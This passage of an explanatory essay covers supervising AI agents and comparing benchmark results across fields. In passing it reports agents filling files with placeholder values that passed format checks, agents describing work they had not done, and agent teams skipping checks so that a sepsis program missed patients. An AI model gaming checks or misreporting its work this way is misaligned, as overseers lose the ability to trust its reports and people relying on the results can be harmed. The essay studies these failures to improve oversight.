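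A better request can prevent some of this, but adding advice about the method may not help. In the building-engineering study described earlier, when Jiang and colleagues also gave agents the engineers' tips and recommended procedures, the success rate fell from 79% to 68%. On one task, modelling a heat pump, the agent followed the engineer's procedure step by step in 15 of 18 runs and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. In another eleven runs, the agent examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a way of operating that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5. A request should usually specify what the result must achieve and leave the method open, though this is a weak rule because the advice did help on two of the eight tasks.

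### Recording who did what

A result credited to AI may have involved a lot of human work or almost none. Recording each part of the supervision shows how much. The entries below are for an invented job at the payments company, where Ines asks an agent to stop the system from refunding the same payment twice.

| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who raised it, who decided it was worth doing, and whether AI changed it | Support staff reported it and Ines gave it priority |
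| Writing the request | The full text, the time it took, and any hints about the method | Ines, 20 minutes; she named the faulty file |
| Answering questions | What the agent asked and what people told it | Ines confirmed that partial refunds count |
| Correcting course | Each redirection, repair and abandoned attempt | Ines stopped one attempt that was rewriting the whole payment system |
| Checking the result | Who or what checked each part, and what nobody checked | Ines read the change and ran the old tests; nobody tried foreign currencies |
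| Taking responsibility | The person who answers for the result and can reverse it | Ines, who approved the release |

The company could truthfully say that AI wrote all the code for this job, but Ines found the faulty file and prevented a bad solution.

For research, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a more detailed form with fixed categories.

| Stage | Categories |
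|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | People supplied it; AI changed its direction; AI originated it |
| Finding the solution | A direct prompt; a sustained dialogue; an automated search or agent |
| Checking the reasoning | Not fully checked; checked by the authors; by an independent expert; by a proof checker |
| Checking computations | None needed; ordinary numerical evidence; a rigorous certificate; a certificate that others have reproduced or formally checked |
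| Writing the explanation | Mainly AI; AI's draft revised by the authors; mainly people |

On this form, ProofCouncil's nine successful solutions in the October round of First Proof would be listed as produced by an automated system, from problems that people supplied, and checked by independent experts. The form separates reasoning from computation because a computer may rigorously confirm a calculation when nobody has checked that the calculation proves the theorem. Tian and Narayanan say that the whole result should be trusted only as much as its weakest essential step.

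Some advise against dividing credit between AI and mathematicians by percentage, since counting lines, hours or ideas would each give a different answer. A short lemma from AI might matter more than twenty pages of routine argument. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) offers a good alternative, a table that lists the paper's main ideas with what the AI proposed and what the mathematician chose, repaired or supplied. Such records depend on people being willing to make them, and *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that researchers, especially those early in their careers, may hide AI's help if they expect to lose credit.

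### When handing over a job saves time

The simplest test is to compare the time a person would need to do the job with the expected time and cost of delegating it. Let *T* be the time to do the job oneself, *b* the time to brief the agent and *r* the time to review its work. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, the reviewer misses a fraction *m* of its failures, and each missed failure eventually costs *L* hours. If the person redoes every job in which they detect a failure, the expected cost of delegating is

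*b* + *r* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*T* + *mL*]

Delegating makes sense if this is less than *T*.

Suppose a job would take an engineer four hours. Briefing the agent takes 0.3 hours, review takes 0.8, and the agent succeeds half the time. If review catches every failure and the engineer redoes those jobs, the expected time is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5 × 4, or 3.1 hours, so delegating saves 0.9 hours on average. If review misses a tenth of the failures and each missed failure adds 20 hours of work later, the engineer redoes 45% of the jobs and 5% are missed failures. The expected time is then 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 20, or 3.9 hours, so delegating saves only 0.1 hours.

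Delegating saves time in the first case if the agent succeeds more than 27.5% of the time, and in the second if it succeeds more than 48% of the time. A trial on 30 past jobs, as suggested earlier, measures the success rate only to within 10 to 18 points. An engineer who measured 50% could therefore be fairly confident that delegating saves time in the first case, but couldn't be sure that it does in the second.

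The formula also helps to decide how carefully to check. If more review would cut the missed failures from 10% to 5%, it would save an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × (20 − 4), or 0.4 hours per job, because the engineer would spend 4 hours redoing a failed job instead of losing 20 hours to the error. The extra review is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 24 minutes. The same reasoning applies to clarifying the request. If 65 minutes of clarification helped as much on other jobs as it did in the study by Jiang and colleagues, and review caught every failure, the clarification would save more time than it took on any job longer than about an hour and a half.

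The formula simplifies real jobs. Sending a faulty result back with one comment may take much less work than redoing it, which favours delegation. A reviewer may also reject good work, and people make mistakes in their own work, so a fair comparison should account for those mistakes in *T*. The formula also leaves out what people learn by doing a job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Developers also did so because they would be faster alone (59%) or because guiding the agent would take more effort than the task (38%).

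### What makes checking cheap or expensive

Work is easy to check when there is a reliable test that takes much less time than the work itself. Lean can check a proof that took weeks to find, and an engineer who has an old program rewritten in a new language can compare the two programs' outputs. Checking is harder when the reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers said that large changes were difficult to review, and 51% said that it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

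Tests are less useful if the agent wrote them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, point out that such tests are not independent evidence, because the reviewer must also check that the tests match the request. For example, a shop might allow returns within 30 days of delivery, but the agent counts from the day of the order. If it makes the same mistake in its tests, they will all pass. The engineer could find the mistake in a minute by writing down two or three expected answers before seeing the code.

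A check should also be hard to pass without doing the work. In nine of Jiang and colleagues' runs, agents that couldn't reach a weather service filled the files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks. Comparing a few values with the original weather records would have exposed the placeholders. Agents' reports can't replace such checks, because they sometimes describe work the agents haven't done.

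The volume of code can make careful review impossible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At ten seconds a line, 15,000 lines would take about 42 hours to read. A team producing this much code has to ask for smaller changes, rely on better tests or accept that nobody will read most of it.

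Reading the code also doesn't reveal everything an agent did, because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code. Many agents ask permission before such actions, but 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%).

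These figures are self-reported, and approving a request to open a web page without close review may be sensible. But 21% said they often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files that way. Limiting what the agent can access is usually more dependable than asking a busy person to approve every step. It also lowers *L*, as do backups and easily reversed changes, so the team can safely spend less time on review.

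### Experts and novices

An expert and a novice can get very different results from the same agent. In the example above, the expert needed four hours to do the job alone and missed a tenth of the agent's failures. Suppose a novice would need twelve hours and would miss half. With the same briefing and review times, delegating takes the novice 4.1 hours on average instead of twelve, a far larger saving than the expert's. But a quarter of the novice's results contain an unnoticed failure, compared with one in twenty of the expert's. At 20 hours each, the novice's unnoticed failures add an average of five hours of work per job, often for someone else, and a company that measures only how much time each person saved will miss those hours.

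*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence for this difference from an experiment in which 54 computer science students each built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent did better on the task but much worse on questions about their own code. Among those students, novices handed in code as accurate as the more skilled students' but understood it less well. A manager who saw only the code couldn't have told which students were likely to notice a fault. The agent used GPT-4.1, which is now old, and a student exercise is very different from professional work.

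Experts can also lose some of their advantage if they stop reading the code. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users, most of them very experienced. Of these, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the codebase.

The person can also make a large difference in other kinds of office work. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 93 freelance workers with agents on 165 tasks from fields such as law, consulting and banking, and matched the tasks to each worker's occupation. Their statistical model treats each score as the sum of the agent's skill, the person's skill and chance. The most skilled quarter of workers, working with an agent, did better than the same agent alone 74% of the time, while the least skilled quarter did so only 27% of the time. The least skilled workers would usually have got better results by handing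 the whole task to the agent.

These two figures probably exaggerate the difference, because Shao and colleagues estimated people's skill from the same sessions, so the top quarter includes some people who were just lucky. The agents working alone also had a prompt designed by an AI researcher, which most employers wouldn't have. The number of messages people sent was almost unrelated to their scores, but good habits in working with AI, which Shao and colleagues counted from a published list, correlated modestly with them (0.26). Gemini CLI had the highest solo score of three similar agents but ranked last when working with people. All the agents date from early 2026 or before.

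Some conversations with AI are much more efficient than others. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) measured how much text people and AI systems exchanged, and found that one travel plan took 70 times as much as another of equally high quality. In the more productive sessions, the AI tended to ask questions early, and people spent less effort correcting misunderstandings later. But when people were summarising related research, longer conversations went with better results.

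Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They may be giving fewer routine approvals and paying closer attention at important moments, though agents that run for longer also give people more chances to interrupt.

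### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Some of this supervision can pass to other agents, but agents in a team may check less than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. But 28 patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

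With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 with the other models. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on a different task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

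The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Each coder focused on its own part. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. This is strong evidence but not proof, partly because the AI model that labelled the behaviours already had each program's final results. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

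Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for making sure the finished program met them, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, and most of the news teams close to it.

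The teams' programs missed more patients, but this also saved money, so the programs were not simply worse. Dividing up the work changed the balance between lives and costs without anyone deciding to change it, which is a problem for a manager. All the agents were Claude models, so teams that use other models, or a mixture, may behave differently. A manager can still apply the remedy with little effort by giving one agent authority over the whole result and personally testing the finished product.

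Using the same model for every agent may also limit how many failures review catches. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of failures will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same failures.

### Whether better models need less supervision

If agents keep improving, the formula suggests that people should eventually stop checking some jobs. With the earlier figures, skipping review saves 0.8 hours per job but lets every failure through, and each one takes up 20 hours. Review saves time overall only if the agent fails on more than 5.6% of jobs, so skipping it would be faster with an agent that succeeded on 95%. Better models may also need shorter requests and fewer corrections, which could reduce supervision time further.

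Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that human effort will instead move to specifying what people want and judging whether they got it. Larger jobs involve more decisions, and many depend on personal preferences or on facts that only one person in the organisation knows. They expect this to remain true even if AI writes nearly all code. Agents could learn many of these preferences from past work and ask about the rest, which would reduce the time people spend on requests, but someone would still have to decide what they wanted.

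The stakes may also rise as people hand over more. If a missed failure wasted 200 hours instead of 20, the same review would be worthwhile until the agent succeeded about 99.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues add that stronger models can make failures harder to see, as with the weather files, and that people may check less as their trust grows.

The evidence so far suggests that supervision is changing rather than disappearing. At Google DeepMind, for example, 88% of code changes still needed a person's help. But that evidence describes current models, and the need for detailed correction could fall quickly. Responsibility doesn't depend only on ability, though, because an employer or customer needs a person or company that can explain a failure, fix it and pay for the damage.

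A team can decide when to stop reviewing a type of job by thoroughly checking a run of typical ones. If 53 in a row have no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5.6%, the rate below which review takes more time than it saves. If a missed failure would waste 200 hours, the team would need about 660 jobs in a row without a failure.

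## Comparing results across fields

An agent that needs little review on one kind of job may need careful review on another, so a team has to know how the agent's ability varies between fields. Fields differ in their units, how far experts agree, how much context the work needs and how easily anyone can check the results. These differences make it hard to establish that a model is better than experts in one field and worse in another, even though published tables often seem to show this.

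Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 79 in robotics and 1,318 for building interactive 3D scenes. The 3D score is a rating from human graders, and if it follows the Elo formula used in chess, Astra's 47-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 means that graders would prefer Astra's work about 57% of the time. Astra's four-point lead in robotics can't be converted this way, and neither lead compares Astra with a person who does the work.

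Disagreement between experts can make a weak model look strong. Suppose a model's work is better than a professional's in a fraction *q* of cases, and graders recognise the better work with probability *a*. The model's observed win rate is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

If the model's work is better than the professional's only one time in ten and graders pick the better work 95% of the time, the model wins 14% of comparisons. In a field where graders are right only 65% of the time, it wins 38%. The model is equally far behind in both fields, but it seems much closer to the professionals in the second.

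A model can match the general standard of an occupation and still fall short of a particular employer's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The models Hong tested that month fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Both the heading and Hong's result could be right if industry standards cover work that anyone in the trade could do from a written brief.

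Models will also tend to look better in fields where their mistakes are harder to find. A false step makes a proof fail, but a grader who reads a consultant's report once may never discover that its main figure is wrong.

### Whether AI capability has a scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal intervals. On a thermometer, which has equal intervals, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. Scores on a mathematics test don't work this way. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

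Inferring ability from a test score takes two steps, first from the score to the skill the test measures, then from that skill to the ability we care about. If both steps are roughly sound, a higher score is evidence of greater ability. But the size of a gap between scores is meaningful only if both steps are almost exact, and in most fields they aren't.

GPT-6 Astra scores 164 in software and 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's index, according to Lee, but the six-point difference doesn't show that the model is better at mathematics. Epoch chose the scale's zero and unit by convention. Lewis points out that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 on the current one. The distances between models also depend on the curve that Epoch assumes between ability and test scores. Astra's rank within each field is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on the size of a point.

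The choice of questions also makes scores hard to compare across fields. In discussing the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that most benchmark developers, including its own, write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Models may therefore score low in one field only because that field's test is newer and harder.

### Human time as a common unit

METR has tried to avoid the problem of units by measuring tasks in every field by how long they take people. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied METR's time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The leading models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR later estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making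 coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Lewis objects that human time may exaggerate differences in ability. As a task gets steadily harder for a person, the time it takes tends to multiply, so equal steps in difficulty become larger and larger steps in time. Lewis gives the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, the 426-minute step between them would be larger than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more believable picture, in which that step was about 1.3 doublings and going from one-second tasks to 293-minute tasks took about 14.

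Converting a gap in horizons into a time lag also makes METR's comparison between fields more useful. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of just under two years, which agrees with METR's own estimate for computer use. Readers can understand a two-year lag without deciding what "fifty times less capable" means, but the conversion assumes that both fields improve at similar rates, which isn't always true. For example, METR found that the distance Tesla's self-driving software could drive took about 20 months to double.

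The time a task takes people also has to predict whether a model will fail it. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for most models, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's own software tasks, the rise is about 80%. Questions about videos fell below the threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, it would stay above 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. But a person can skip through a long video to find the answer, so this isn't a useful estimate of the model's time horizon. The price of freelance programming jobs was also a poor measure of difficulty, with no significant correlation with how often OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

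Even where time predicts difficulty, an hour in one field may not equal an hour in another, because METR's times came from different kinds of people. The SWE-bench times are for an engineer who knows the code, while those for METR's own suite come from newcomers. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself. These choices can make a large difference. Lewis reports that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks from METR's own codebase.

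Lewis is therefore right that a ratio of two horizons isn't a ratio of two abilities. But employers pay for hours of work, so a horizon of two minutes in one field and two hours in another is a good reason to give models different jobs in each. Horizon levels need regular updating. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, with the agent taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The tasks in the original OSWorld took people about two minutes. The agent's time doesn't give a horizon, which is based on how long people take, but computer use is clearly no longer limited to jobs of a minute or two.

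### Two ways to compare occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) tests whether professionals prefer a model's work to a peer's. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. According to Gizmodo, graders from the same field compared the products without knowing which were AI-made, and rated each as better than, as good as or worse than the other.

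The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues released in October 2025, tests whether an agent could have done a job that somebody paid for. Jiang and colleagues list both benchmarks in their survey of tests for agents.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own experience | Real freelance jobs |
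| Human comparison | The professional's own product | What the freelancer delivered |
| Score | Share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties | Share of projects that the AI completes acceptably |

The first results were very different. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of GDPval comparisons, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects.

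The length and variety of the projects probably explain much of this difference. Freelance jobs such as animation, architecture and game development need specialised software and several pieces that fit together, and a client can refuse the whole job if one piece is wrong. If an agent gets each piece right 48% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 0.48<sup>5</sup>, or 2.5%, of five-piece projects. This example uses five pieces because that number matches the result, and it wrongly treats winning a comparison as the same as being acceptable, but it shows that the two scores needn't conflict. GDPval is more relevant to a manager who wants one memo, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to one who wants to hand over a whole commission.

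GDPval scores have risen well above the first results. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and by 2026 the best model had reached roughly 74%. The 2.5% success rate on freelance projects is also out of date. It comes from agents several generations older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it isn't evidence that agents still fail nearly all such projects.

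People often treat 50% as parity on GDPval, but that is too low because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good workers tie in a fraction *τ* of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, so the expected rate of wins and ties is

(1 − *τ*)/2 + *τ* = (1 + *τ*)/2

The score counts ties as wins, so parity is above 50%. With ties in 20% of comparisons, parity is 60%, and Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% is 12.4 points below it. A score of 74% is above parity unless graders call nearly half of all comparisons ties.

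Comparing occupations is riskier because the public set has only five tasks for each. Suppose a model has a 48% chance of winning or tying each task in all 44 occupations. By chance, we should expect it to win or tie all five tasks in about one occupation, and none in one or two. Luck alone could therefore explain a headline that AI beats one profession but not another. Asking more graders to judge the same five tasks would reduce disagreement about those tasks, but it wouldn't make them more typical of the occupation.

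Results also vary by file type. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations than on plain text. On spreadsheets, Opus 4.1 won 45% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 36%. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting may have influenced the graders. An occupation that produces slides could therefore seem easier for AI than one that produces plain text, even if the content were equally good. GDPval also leaves out work that develops through conversation with a client or colleague, which is a larger part of some jobs than others.

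A third benchmark, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), tests eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately omits government, property and insurance. Kan and colleagues chose these fields because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where the strongest models are worth their price. The best model scored 12% at the start of November. In a later update, they call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. That criticism is fair for an investor who wants to follow the strongest models, but GDPval is more useful to an insurance company. Comparing the 12% with the 74% can't show that models got worse, or that chip designers' jobs are safer from AI than estate agents' jobs, because the two tests use different tasks and define success differently.

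### Variation within one science

Results can differ widely even within a single field. The Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), from late 2025, has 1,125 questions based on 43 research situations in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that GPT-5 averaged between 0.60 and 0.75 in each field on the SDE, compared with 0.86 on GPQA Diamond.

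Within chemistry, it scored 0.85 on planning syntheses, which means working backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist can obtain. It scored 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which are patterns of signals that depend on how the molecule's atoms are arranged. The average of the two scores is 0.54. But if each score were the chance of completing that step and the failures were independent, a project that needed both steps would succeed only about 20% of the time.

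A model's score on SDE's questions is a poor guide to how well it does on projects, even on the same subject. SDE includes eight projects in which models propose ideas, test them and revise them. The models answered questions about synthesis well, but their plans for making molecules often didn't work. In the project on transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom, GPT-5 and two other models found the best candidates among millions, although they had done badly on the related questions.

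Using several models together may not make up for the weaknesses of each one. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between the errors of any two leading models was above 0.8, and they often gave the same wrong answer to the hardest questions. We would also need chemists' scores on the same questions to say that GPT-5 was better than chemists at synthesis and worse at interpreting spectra, because the spectra questions could have been harder for everyone.

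Models newer than GPT-5 have made large gains in science, but their strengths still vary. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of scientific work with software tools and Fable 5.2 first on a test of physics reasoning. A laboratory that chose a model by its average science score could easily pick the weaker one for its own work.

### Forecasting, where the score is clear

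Forecasting avoids many of these problems. People and models can answer the same question on the same day, and their answers can be scored against what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of AI bots since 2024. In the spring 2026 round, it gave both teams the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots and chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot qualify.

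For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and q is the probability the professionals gave. If the bot team gave 60% and the professionals gave 70%, the bot team would score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. The table uses the scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column treats every question as a yes-or-no question.

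| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

In summer 2026 the ten professionals led the ten bots by only 0.26 points per question. Wilson's *p*-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about six points either way. The data are compatible with the professionals giving 70% where the bots gave 66%, or with a similar lead for the bots.

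The choice of measure can change the conclusion even here. In the spring round, the professionals scored better on 64% of questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots would have been well behind on a scale like GDPval's, which counts only who won, but they were close to level on average score.

Results also differ between teams and individuals. The best individual bot beat one of the ten professionals in the spring and six of the ten by the summer. The share of professionals beaten is useful for comparing fields because it depends only on rank and doesn't need equal intervals. It still depends on who the ten people are, and the best of 274 bots was probably lucky as well as good. Using more bots didn't improve the team's score, which was −12.08 for all 274 together.

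Another comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result but has weaker data about people. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, who have a long record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that follows prediction markets will change its forecast when the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to the news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable and new human forecasts could test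 it.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people. Results from three comparisons with different weaknesses now indicate that the gap is small, which is better evidence than any one of them. The comparisons cover questions that events will settle, mostly within months, so they don't show that a model can decide which questions a government or company should ask.

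### A checklist for reading a cross-field table

1. Write down the unit of each row. Compare models within a row before comparing rows, and don't subtract a score in one unit from a score in another.
2. Find the human score in every row, and who the people were. If one row uses specialists who know the project and another uses newcomers, part of the difference comes from the people.
3. Work out what score would mean parity. It is zero on Metaculus' scale and somewhat above 50% on GDPval's, and a pass rate has no parity point until people have taken the same test.
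4. Look for the rate at which experts in each field agree. Where it is low, expect scores to be closer to parity than the work deserves.
5. Count the tasks in each row. With five or ten per field, ignore the order of the fields unless the differences are very large.
6. Check that every row uses the same model, scaffold and budget. A table that takes its software score from November and its chemistry score from the previous year partly measures the progress between them.
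7. Ask how graders would have noticed a mistake, and how long they had to look.
8. Find the row closest to the job in question, then read two or three of its tasks. If the job needs several skills, look at the weakest one before the average.
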